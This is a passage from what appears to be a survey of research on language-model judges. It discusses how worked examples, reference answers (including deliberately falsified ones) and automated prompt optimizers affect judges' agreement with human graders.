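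The number of examples mattered less. Popov and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight examples, with five random draws of each, and the average changed only modestly. Results varied noticeably from draw to draw with one example but were fairly stable with two or more.

Two examples chosen to cover many types and severities of error raised the score from 39.3 to 44.8, while three gave 42.9 and four gave 44.2. With two examples, the judge found 39.8% of the errors the linguists had marked, up from 30.9%, but the share of its own marks that the linguists agreed with fell from 53.8% to 51.1%.

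Good examples partly replaced detailed instructions. Without examples, a short version of the instructions scored 34.2, about 5 points below the detailed version. With the two examples, the short version scored 45.7, slightly above the detailed version. But the examples didn't make up for a weaker prompt. When the researchers replaced the GEMBA-MQM prompt's own examples with these two, its score rose from 27.0 to 34.7, still below the detailed instructions without examples.

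The gain was much smaller when the researchers applied the short instructions and the two English–Russian examples to five other language pairs. Other people had marked these translations, and the judge was now GPT-5.4.

| Translations | Score without examples | Score with the two examples |
|---|---|---|
| English–Russian | 34.2 | 45.7 |
| English–German | 38.9 | 39.2 |
| Chinese–English | 47.7 | 50.0 |
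| Czech–German | 29.7 | 28.3 |
| English–Italian | 22.2 | 19.4 |
| English–Chinese | 20.4 | 18.3 |

The language of the examples doesn't seem to be the main reason. For German and Chinese–English, the researchers also tried two examples in the right language pair, and these did no better than the Russian ones. The three datasets where the score fell used a different marking scheme, and their annotators marked far fewer errors. On the Italian translations, adding examples raised the share of human-marked errors that the judge found from 51.0% to 60.1%, but lowered the share of the judge's marks that matched a human mark from 14.2% to 11.6%.

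The examples had apparently made the judge as thorough as the Russian experts, which counted against it when it was compared with less thorough annotators. Popov and colleagues conclude that their overall design transfers well to other languages, but the large benefit of the examples did not transfer. Some of the English–Russian gain may also have arisen because the researchers chose the instructions and the number of examples by comparing scores on those same translations.

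### Too many "yes" examples

A set of worked examples also shows the judge how often each verdict occurs. If three examples out of four end in "yes", a judge might treat "yes" as the usual answer. Earlier research found this tendency in language models that classify text, and *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested for it in a judge.

Their judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It accepted or rejected each of a video model's answers by comparing it with a reference answer. The questions came from the benchmarks NExT-QA, whose reference answers are often phrases, and MSVD-QA, whose reference answers are mostly single words. The researchers tested the judge on the same 200 answers from each benchmark with four different sets of four worked examples in its prompt. One set had one "yes" verdict, two sets had two, and one set had three.

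Two people graded every answer without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on about 85% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.69 on NExT-QA and 0.70 on MSVD-QA, and Claude Opus 4.7 decided the rest. The final labels were "yes" for 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers.

| Benchmark | "Yes" examples out of four | Judge accepts | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Kappa |
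|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.36 |
| NExT-QA | 2 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.17 |
| NExT-QA | 2 | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.30 |
| NExT-QA | 3 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.19 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 | 0.34 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 | 61.5% | 35 | 39 | 0.21 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 | 66.0% | 32 | 27 | 0.35 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 | 0.21 |

With three "yes" examples in the prompt, the judge's acceptance rate was about 30 percentage points above the human rate on NExT-QA and about 20 points above it on MSVD-QA. With three "no" examples, it stayed within 2 points of the human rate on both benchmarks.

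Raw agreement would not have revealed the problem. On NExT-QA, the judge agreed with people on 63.5% of answers when it had three "yes" examples, and on 59% and 65.5% with the two balanced sets. With the skewed examples, the judge wrongly rejected fewer answers but wrongly accepted more, so the number of errors hardly changed while the video model's score rose from roughly the right level to 86%. A team could easily mistake such a rise for an improvement in the model it was testing.

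Ahmad and colleagues attribute the one-sided effect to the judge's existing tendency to accept answers. In their view, extra "yes" examples reinforce this tendency, while extra "no" examples must first overcome it. The results don't show this tendency very clearly. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did. The researchers didn't record how close the judge came to the other verdict in each case, which would have tested their explanation directly.

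The experiment also used only one set of examples for each kind of skew. The set with three "yes" verdicts had a different mix of questions, with more about the order of events and fewer about causes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this can't explain the jump, because average scores on the three types of question differed by only about 9 points. This is reasonable, but a skewed set with the usual mix would have been better evidence. The judge is also small and agreed poorly with people under every prompt, so a stronger model may be less affected by the examples.

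The right balance of "yes" and "no" examples is also unclear. Ahmad and colleagues recommend equal numbers, but people accepted a little over half of the answers on both benchmarks, so equal numbers were also close to the true proportions. A team whose system is right 95% of the time can't tell from these results whether half of its examples should be rejections or only one in twenty.

### The luck of the draw

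The judge graded the same answers with both balanced sets of examples, and the sets had the same number of "yes" verdicts, but kappa on NExT-QA was 0.17 with one set and 0.30 with the other. The gap on MSVD-QA was about as large. Chance plays some part in a sample of 200, but a team that tried only one set would have formed a rather different opinion of its judge depending on which set it used.

Single examples were even less predictable. Ahmad and colleagues drew five different examples and used each one alone to score the video model on the full NExT-QA test set. The judge accepted 55.11% of the answers with no example, and 71.20%, 58.74%, 58.40%, 53.06% or 63.56% with one, depending on which example was used.

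The best of the five draws was the first, which the researchers had made for a pilot test. If they had stopped there, they would have reported that one example raised the score by 16.09 points. The average gain over all five was 5.88 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.126). On MSVD-QA, the same first example lowered the score by 4.6 points.

These figures are the judge's acceptance rates, not its agreement with people, so a higher figure may only mean that the judge was more lenient. They also combine the examples' effects on the judge and on the video model, which was given the same examples before it answered. Ahmad and colleagues think that examples with longer answers led the video model to give longer answers, which helped on NExT-QA and hurt on MSVD-QA. This is hard to reconcile with the 200-answer samples, where the video model's answers were identical whichever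 examples it was given.

The verdict in the example seems to have mattered here as well. Examples that ended in "yes" gave average scores about 5 points higher on NExT-QA and about 7 points higher on MSVD-QA than examples that ended in "no". This is only weak support for the effect of skewed sets, because the comparison included just two examples of each kind.

Using several examples reduced the variation. Except for the set with three "yes" verdicts, the four-example sets gave NExT-QA scores within about 4 points of each other, while scores from single examples spanned 18 points. Popov and colleagues saw the same pattern in translation, where results were unstable with one example and two were enough to steady them. A comparison of one-shot and zero-shot prompts that uses only one example therefore gives little evidence about one-shot prompts in general. Ahmad and colleagues recommend testing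 at least four draws and reporting the average and the spread.

The order of the examples may also matter. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which reordering the same examples changed a language model's accuracy by up to 30 points. That study tested text classification with older models. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order fixed, so they didn't measure how much it affects a judge.

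### Fixed, random and retrieved examples

A team with a few hundred labelled examples must choose which to include in the prompt. It can use the same examples every time, draw new ones at random for each answer, or retrieve the ones most similar to the answer being graded. Retrieval seems best because similar examples should be the most informative.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Es, 2025) compared all three. Es wrote the post for Ragas, which makes software for evaluating AI systems, so its results are better treated as tentative. The test used about 200 long answers to specialist questions. People had marked each answer as a pass or a fail, and the judge's prompt included an expert's notes on what a good answer should contain. The table gives F1 scores against the human verdicts.

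| Judge | No examples | Fixed | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 86.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 | 95.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.4 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.4 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 91.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.9 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 82.4 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.0 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
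| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 89.5 | 80.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Average | 84.1 | 85.9 | 84.3 | 84.7 |

Retrieval had no clear advantage, and fixed examples did better for six of the nine judges. With about 200 answers, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance, and Es gives only one figure for each combination. Ahmad and colleagues found that results varied between draws, so another fixed set might have changed the ranking of the methods.

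The differences between judges are larger. The four judges at the top of the table gained between 3 and 9 points from every kind of example, while two small, cheap models at the bottom lost between 5 and 13. A team that moves to a cheaper judge should therefore test its examples again.

Strong models don't always benefit from examples, however. The ten newer judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested on exam answers gained little accuracy from longer prompts with examples, but they were already right more than 96% of the time. Es's strong judges started at about 87 and had more room to improve.

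Examples may even hurt a model that reasons before it answers. *MedUPS* (2026), a study of diagnosis in unusual medical cases, added five solved cases to the prompt, and accuracy fell for every open model and for both versions of the frontier models it tested. The solved cases gave the diagnosis without any reasoning, and the models probably copied this and reasoned too briefly. The drop was largest for models that had reasoned most without examples.

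Diagnosis is a different task from judging, and the reasoning model o3-mini did better with examples in Es's test. Es's labelled cases included a written reason for each verdict, which could explain the difference if the prompt contained those reasons. A team with a reasoning judge could easily compare examples that explain the verdict with examples that only state it.

Some researchers choose examples for variety instead of similarity, as Popov and colleagues did with types of error. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) grouped stories by their human ratings and took representative examples from the groups to show the judge different kinds of rating. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes a method called ALLURE, which keeps adding cases where the judge's verdict was far from the correct one. This should target the judge's weaknesses,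 but it also fills the prompt with unusual cases. Other teams use a prompt optimizer to choose the examples.

The most similar example possible is another answer to the same question. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which studies whether AI agents handle private information properly, gave judges people's annotations of other responses to the same prompt. In use, the judge is given two annotated responses and then grades a new one. Annotations raised agreement between every pair of judges, and the more of them a judge was given, the better its labels matched a carefully checked set of human labels. But the condition with the most annotations included people's verdicts on the response being graded. The judge could score well there by copying them, so that result can't show how well it would grade a new response.

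## Experiments that supply, withhold or falsify a reference answer

A judge grading the answer "July 1969" has to rely on its training for the date of the Apollo 11 landing, unless the prompt includes the reference answer "20 July 1969", in which case it only has to compare two dates. Comparing is usually easier, and reference answers have raised judges' agreement with people more reliably than rewritten instructions or worked examples have. But the reference has to be correct, and the judge has to use it. Researchers have tested both conditions by giving judges faulty references, including some they falsified themselves.

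### Mathematics questions in MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4, acting as a judge, accepted wrong solutions to simple maths problems that it could solve when asked directly. They tested it on 10 maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, and GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 judgments.

Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging reduced the failures to 6 of 20, but it still tended to repeat mistakes from the candidate answers. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate call, without seeing those answers, and added its solution to the judge's prompt as a reference. This reduced the failures to 3 of 20.

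GPT-4 could work out everything in this test's reference for itself. The reference helped because GPT-4 had written it without being influenced by a wrong answer. The method therefore depends on the judge solving the problem correctly alone, and GPT-4 often didn't. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found faults in 15 of the references that GPT-4 had written for 40 maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench. Either the answer was wrong or invalid reasoning led to a correct one.

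One MT-Bench question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. GPT-4's reference answer drops a minus sign and gives an area of 0, with the incorrect explanation that the three points lie on a line. A judge that followed this reference would reject every correct answer, and many teams used MT-Bench with these references for years.

### Questions the judge can't answer

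Krumdick and colleagues tested how much a reference helps when the judge doesn't know the answer. Their study, updated in April 2026, is the most detailed on this point. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions, with corrected references.

Six models answered all 200 questions, which produced 1,200 responses, 960 of them on finance. Each response got three human grades, and the graders marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of cases where the graders reached no clear verdict.

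Five of the six models then served as judges, with no reference, a reference the judge had written itself, or one written by a person. The judges had also answered the questions as candidates, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer. The table shows agreement (kappa) with the human graders when the judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own reference | Could not answer: human reference |
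|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o judged with its own answers as references, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't. On the questions it couldn't answer, it did better with no reference. The prompt described the reference as "always correct", so GPT-4o graded other answers against its own wrong ones. With a human reference, its kappa rose to 0.83.

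This also explains why the MT-Bench method looked so good. A self-written reference helped all five judges on questions they could answer, and those questions were the majority for GPT-4o. A team that measured only overall agreement would see an improvement and might miss that the judge had become less accurate on the hardest questions.

The judges also graded single responses as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o's kappa over all questions was 0.47 with no reference, 0.52 with its own reference and 0.68 with a human one. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller and weaker judge, reached 0.63 with human references, higher than GPT-4o without them. Repeating the test with a second set of instructions hardly changed the results.

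All of these judges are old now, and current models could probably answer most of the questions. But the finding is about the limits of whichever model does the judging, so a team that uses a current model to grade answers at the edge of its ability should expect the same weakness.

### When the graders use the same reference

The human graders in this study worked from the same references that the researchers later gave the judges. Their guidelines required them to report any error they found in a reference but to grade "as if the reference is correct". The human labels therefore partly record whether a response matches the reference, which gives a judge with the same reference an advantage in predicting them.

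One finance question, about a loan-to-value ratio, shows how this could matter. The ratio is normally the size of a loan divided by the appraised value of the assets securing it. The reference answer first subtracts $20 million from the appraised value, for the part of the loan that the lender has to retain, and gets 34.5%. Dividing by the full value gives 33.3%. Graders who followed the guidelines would reject 33.3%, and so would a judge with the reference. A judge without it might well accept 33.3%, and the study would count that as the judge's error.

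Another comparison in the study gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain depends on giving the judges the same reference text that the graders used. For the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues replaced the human references with GPT-4o's answers, which the graders hadn't worked from. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's correct answers and 0.69 with the human references, so about two thirds of the gain appeared without the shared text. The true share could be quite different, because each figure has a margin of error of about 0.07 and because the graders had used the human references to decide which of GPT-4o's answers were correct.

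The same comparison suggests that checking reference answers drafted by a model, instead of writing new ones, could save money. Checking takes less work, and the checked answers were nearly as useful to the judges. Krumdick and colleagues recommend such checking as a minimum, and warn that a judge's preference for its own responses gets stronger when it also wrote the reference.

### Judges that accept too much

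*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with and without references on a larger scale. The benchmark has 1,000 problems in maths, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. At least two people labelled every answer. The table gives the accuracy of six of the twelve open-weight judges tested both ways.

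| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

Eleven of the twelve judges scored 6 to 19 points higher with the reference. The exception was the smallest Llama model, which scored below chance either way and apparently couldn't do the comparison. Among the Qwen3 models, the 8B model with references was far more accurate than the 235B model without them.

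Even with a reference answer, judges rejected correct answers that listed several values in a different order or gave an equivalent formula in a different form. Llama-3.3 70B judged 89% of numerical answers correctly but only 68% of formulas. For tasks like these, adding a criterion that order and form don't matter could reduce such errors.

Judges without a reference also tend to err toward giving wrong answers too much credit. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) found this in a study covering three languages, *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first checked how much each judge knew about the task it was grading, then varied whether and where the prompt included a reference.

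This leniency narrows the gap between the scores of strong and weak systems. The judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study were also more likely to accept a wrong response if they had written it themselves, and the difference was largest when they had no reference or one they had written. Human-written references reduced both the errors and the favouritism.

Some gains from adding a reference are smaller. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes judges trained for six languages. Their agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.69 to 0.75 with a reference and 0.63 to 0.68 without one. When the reference was in the language of the task, kappa was 0.59 to 0.73, so a team working in several languages can't assume that translating its references will help.

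### False references

To test the effect of wrong references, Krumdick and colleagues had people edit the human references so that each led to a wrong final answer but otherwise looked the same. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa was 0.69 with the correct reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong one. In most of the new errors, the judges rejected a correct response. References taken at random from other questions did no harm, with a kappa of 0.50.

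The judges didn't always follow the incorrect references. Sometimes they misread them, and in a few cases a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and graded the response correctly.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge will apply a reference that contradicts what it learned in training, and they counted it as a failure when the judge overruled the reference. A team may need a judge to apply such a reference when a fact has changed since the model's training or when a test uses fictional facts.

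Each question had a true reference answer, a false one, and a candidate answer matching each reference. Pairing each reference with each candidate gives four combinations, which the Apollo question illustrates.

| Reference in the prompt | Candidate answer | Verdict the judge should give |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July 1969 (true) | Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. | Correct |
| 20 July 1969 (true) | Apollo 11 landed on 4 May 1982. | Incorrect |
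| 4 May 1982 (false) | Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. | Incorrect |
| 4 May 1982 (false) | Apollo 11 landed on 4 May 1982. | Correct |

They calculated accuracy separately for the true and the false references. With N questions, each kind of reference produces 2N verdicts, one on a matching answer and one on a non-matching answer, so:

accuracy = (matching answers accepted + non-matching answers rejected) / 2N

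The difference between the two accuracies shows how much a judge's performance depends on agreeing with the reference. The difference would be zero for a judge that only compared the texts.

The researchers tested 13 judges on questions from four datasets. For "random" swaps, they replaced the reference answer with another of the same type from the dataset, such as a different person's name. For "plausible" swaps, they replaced it with a believable wrong answer from GPT-5. The largest failures came from random swaps on SciQ, a set of school science questions, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with true references to 49.8% with false ones.

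GPT-4o scored 49.8% because it rejected most answers, not because it was guessing. It rejected 85.5% of the true answers, as it should have given the false reference, but accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched that reference. The score is the average of these two rates. The next table shows both rates for several judges on the same SciQ questions.

| Judge | Accepts answers that match the false reference | Rejects true answers that contradict it |
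|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 74.6% |

Lee and colleagues argue that the problem persists as models become more capable. They compared model sizes on another dataset, NQ-Open, where Qwen2.5-32B lost more accuracy than Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen3-30B lost more than Qwen3-4B. These results support the narrower claim that making a model larger doesn't solve the problem.

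The study's results for GPT-5 contradict its broader claim. GPT-5's accuracy on the random SciQ swaps fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and it never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the failure is probably much less common in current judges, although the study tested no newer models.

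Training a model to reason seems to help, but reasoning alone isn't enough. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B accepted answers that matched the false reference, but it also accepted most of the true answers. GPT-4o did worse on the random SciQ swaps when asked to reason step by step, and the gap between true and false references widened from 48.7 points to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found that GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference in all of them.

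Other changes to the prompt did little better. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference narrowed GPT-4o's gap to 34.1 points, and worked examples of swapped references left it at 49.2.

Several results suggest that the judges could follow the instructions and that the content of the false references caused the gap. The gap almost disappeared when the false reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question. It was larger when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. This fits Alloula and colleagues' finding that judges applied unfamiliar safety rules well unless the rules conflicted with ones they had already learned.

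Judges followed wrong references in the study by Krumdick and colleagues but ignored them in the study by Lee and colleagues, probably because the two studies used different kinds of error. A long financial solution with one altered step is hard to recognise as wrong, while a school science answer replaced by an unrelated term is obviously wrong. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found much smaller drops for plausible swaps than for random ones.

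Krumdick and colleagues scored verdicts against the truth, so judges lost points for following a false reference, whereas Lee and colleagues scored verdicts against the reference, so judges lost points for departing from it. GPT-5's tendency to follow the reference is useful when references are correct or define a fictional world. If a reference is mistaken, both GPT-5 and GPT-4o will reject most correct answers, but GPT-5 will also accept nearly every answer that repeats the mistake, so teams have more reason to check their references as judges get better at following them.

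### Telling the judge how to use the reference

Most of these experiments concern questions with one correct answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested references on more open-ended requests, such as rewriting a text or summarising it in a particular way. Their judges saw each pair of responses in both orders and chose the better one, and they measured how often the choice matched the human preference.

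The study used 11 open-weight judges and five datasets with 1,385 pairs in total, and GPT-4o wrote the references. The paper recommends a method called RefEval, which instructs the judge to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each response matches it and discourage content that goes beyond it. The results can be used to separate the effect of the reference from that of the prompt's wording.

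| Instructions | No reference | With GPT-4o's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Older prompt | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| Prompt by Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | 79.1% |

Better wording alone added 1.4 points and the reference alone added 1.7. Together they added 6.8, so more than half of the gain appeared only when the judge had both a reference and instructions for using it. A team that added a reference to its old prompt and saw little improvement may therefore gain more by telling the judge what the reference is for.

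The new instructions also change the standard a little by telling the judge to penalise extra content. This suits the largest group of difficult cases, in which researchers gave the worse response an attractive style or format. Accuracy on those cases rose from 61.7% with the older prompt to 74.9% with RefEval. On the MT-Bench pairs, which weren't designed that way, it rose only from 74.6% to 76.7%.

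Weak judges gained the most. Mistral 7B rose from 47.0% to 69.6% and Llama-3 8B from 60.1% to 77.5%, though about 12 of Llama-3 8B's 17 points came from the wording alone. Llama-3.1 70B started at 85.2% and gained less than a point. GPT-4o scored 86.9% with the older prompt and 87.6% with RefEval and its own references.

The quality of the reference mattered less here than in the finance study. With Llama-3.1 70B as the judge, average accuracy on four of the datasets was 85.6% with references by GPT-4o, 85.0% with references by the much weaker Mistral Nemo and 83.2% with none. A decent attempt at a rewriting task can still show a judge what the request involves, whereas a finance solution that ends with the wrong number is worse than no reference.

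### Tasks with many good answers

A single reference is a problem when good answers can differ from it. If the question is "Name a moon of Jupiter" and the reference is "Europa", a judge that only compares texts will reject "Io". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges with references gave low scores to correct short factual answers that the references left out. Averaging the scores of several judges doesn't help, because they all have the same incomplete reference and make the same mistake.

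For closed questions, the obvious solution is to list every acceptable answer or to say that the list is incomplete. This doesn't work for open-ended writing tasks such as MT-Bench's travel blog about Hawaii. MT-Bench omits references for such tasks and uses them for subjects such as maths and reasoning.

The tests by Shi and colleagues show less about such tasks than the paper's title suggests. They left out brainstorming and open questions from one dataset, partly because judgments about them are more subjective. In another, they kept only the pairs on which all human annotators agreed. These choices make the human labels more reliable, but also favour requests where one response is clearly closer to what the user asked for.

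Using several references helps slightly if the judge considers them one at a time. Shi and colleagues had models from different companies write references, ran the judge once with each and took a majority vote. Average accuracy on four datasets rose from 78.2% with a single reference to 78.9%, but this took several times as much computation. Accuracy fell to 76.2% when they put three references into one prompt and asked which response was closer to them.

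Criteria may be a better way than a reference answer to give the judge the same information. In the BIGGEN-Bench tests by Yamauchi and colleagues, a reference helped GPT-4o much less when the prompt already had detailed criteria. A list of what a good answer must include can allow for many different answers, without the unintended requirements on tone, length and examples that a single reference can introduce. A team that does use a reference for an open-ended task should tell the judge which features of the reference matter, and check how often the judge rejects good answers that take a different approach.

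### An answer key or a leaked label

A reference answer contains no verdict, so giving one to the judge isn't leakage in itself. The judge can use it as a teacher uses an answer key. But a reference can leak information about the human labels if its author has seen them.

Suppose the human graders accepted "July 1969" and the judge rejected it. Someone on the team notices the disagreement and changes the reference to "20 July 1969; the month and year are enough". The judge now agrees with the graders on that answer. The team learns nothing from this about how the judge will handle the next question, because they will write that reference without having seen the human verdict.

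A useful test is whether the reference would have been the same if every human verdict had been the opposite. It would have been the same if someone wrote it from the question and reliable sources before the grading began. Krumdick and colleagues pass this test because they finished their references before anyone graded the responses. Their graders used the same references, which affects what the labels mean, but no verdict influenced the references.

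A team would fail the test if it used the response that graders liked best as the reference, because the judge in a pairwise comparison could pick the winner by noticing which response was identical to the reference. Notes describing the mistakes in a candidate answer would also leak the verdict on that answer, even if they were labelled as a reference.

Selective corrections are harder to spot. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 82 of 100 answers, and rewording a reference changes its verdict one time in ten for no good reason. A team that rewords all 100 references will fix about 2 errors and introduce about 8. If it rewords only the 18 where the judge was wrong, it will fix about 2 and introduce none, so measured agreement will rise even though the new references are no better.

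A similar issue affects the evidence that human references help strong judges. Shi and colleagues had a language expert improve GPT-4o's references for 23 of the 319 cases in their hardest dataset, and they report the following accuracy for all 319 cases.

| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o's references | With 23 edited references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
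| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

Although the expert saw neither the candidate responses nor the human labels, the researchers had drawn the 23 cases at random from those where GPT-4o's verdict disagreed with the human label. For GPT-4o, the edits could correct errors but had almost no chance of causing new ones. Its gain of 1.6 points amounts to about five cases. This selection affects the other judges less, though they probably found many of the same cases difficult. Choosing the 23 cases without looking at the labels would have made the test fairer.

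A team should still correct a reference it knows to be wrong. Graders often discover errors in a key, and the triangle question shows what happens if nobody corrects them. The safe procedure is to review all the references, or a random sample, instead of only those where the judge and the graders disagree. After a correction, people need to regrade every answer to that question, and the team needs to rerun every prompt it is comparing.

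Even without a leak, measured agreement can be misleading if the judge is tested with references it won't have in use. A team might pay experts to write references for 200 test questions, then run the judge on thousands of customer questions that have none. With GPT-4o in the finance study, the team would report a kappa of 0.68 for a judge whose kappa without references is about 0.47. The team should test the judge with the kind of reference it will have in practice, whether written by an expert, by a model with a person checking it, or by the judge itself.

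## Searches that fit the judge's prompt to human labels

People wrote most of the prompts in the experiments described so far and compared only a few at a time. A prompt optimizer is a program that tries many prompts and uses human labels to decide which to keep. Wen and colleagues used one to find the prompts they then moved between datasets.

Prompt optimizers can raise a judge's agreement with people on cases not used in the search. But the score that guided the search is an unreliable measure of the gain. It is about right in some studies, while in others almost all of the gain it shows disappears on new cases.

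### How a prompt optimizer works

Most optimizers that rewrite instructions repeat the same few steps:

1. Run the judge with the current prompt on some labelled cases.
2. Show a language model the cases where the judge disagreed with people, and ask it for a better prompt.
3. Run the judge with the new prompt and calculate its agreement with the human labels.
4. Keep the new prompt if it scores better, then go back to step 1 until the budget runs out.

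Suppose the Apollo prompt has no rule about incomplete answers, and the judge accepts "July 1969" where people rejected it. The rewriting model reads this case and adds a rule that an answer must include everything the question asks for. If the judge then agrees with people on 84 of 100 labelled cases instead of 82, the optimizer keeps the rule. Only the text of the prompt changes. *RubricWorld* (2026), for example, left three grading models unchanged and tracked their errors through 100 rounds of edits to the scoring criteria.

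Many optimizers use one group of labelled cases for step 2 and another, the development set, for step 3. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) describes such a search, in which the rewriting model never saw the development cases or their answers and so couldn't copy their details into the prompt. Part of the winning prompt's development score is still usually due to luck, so the finished judge needs a separate test set. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) used 100 essays to rewrite the rubric, 100 to check the rewrites and, on one of its datasets, 1,100 for the final test.

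An optimizer can also raise a badly chosen score without improving the judge. *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tuned judges for a LinkedIn assistant that extracts details such as job location from recruiters' requests. TextGrad, an existing optimizer that maximizes accuracy, reached about 87% accuracy on the location task, but the judge's kappa fell from 0.04 with the starting prompt to −0.06. About 78% of the cases had the same label, and the search had pushed the judge toward giving every case that label.

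### Instructions, rules, criteria and examples

Optimizers differ mainly in which part of the prompt they change. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on the same judging task.

*GEPA* (2025) introduces a search that rewrites the instructions. It tries each new prompt on a small batch of cases and runs only the promising ones on more of the development set. It also keeps several prompts at once, which makes it less likely to get stuck on one that did well early. For example, if one prompt gets 80 cases right and another gets 75, but only the second gets a certain question about names right, GEPA keeps both and can build on either.

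At each step, SIMBA either adds a rule to the judge's prompt or changes the worked examples, based on how the judge did on earlier cases.

Rubric synthesis, which Kleinkop and colleagues designed as a cheap alternative, changes only the scoring criteria. A stronger model reads some labelled cases, then writes six new sets of criteria and six revisions of the current set. The judge tries these twelve sets and the current one on the same small batch of development cases, and the best-performing set goes into the prompt. The medium version used batches of 16 cases and the small version used batches of five, so a single verdict that was correct by chance could determine which set was chosen.

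The other two optimizers change only the worked examples. They can't try every combination, because there are about 2.4 billion ways to choose up to 16 examples from a pool of 32, even ignoring their order. Simulated annealing adds, removes or swaps one example at a time. It sometimes accepts a worse set, which helps it move on from a set that no single change would improve. It does this less often as the search goes on. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) compares high-scoring sets with low-scoring ones and tries new sets that resemble the high-scoring ones. Kleinkop and colleagues removed the chosen examples from the development set, since the judge could otherwise score well by copying their verdicts.

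It isn't settled whether instructions or examples carry over better to new cases. Earlier research favoured examples, but *GEPA* reports that its rewritten instructions can do better.

### Optimizing a judge while it is in use

Kleinkop and colleagues studied judges that keep receiving human feedback after deployment. They tested two models as judges, GPT-5.4-nano and a compressed version of the open model Gemma 4. They built streams of 500 conversation turns from FairBotBench, a benchmark of 600 German and English conversations with shopping chatbots. Each judge rated every turn from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each rating with the average of three human ratings.

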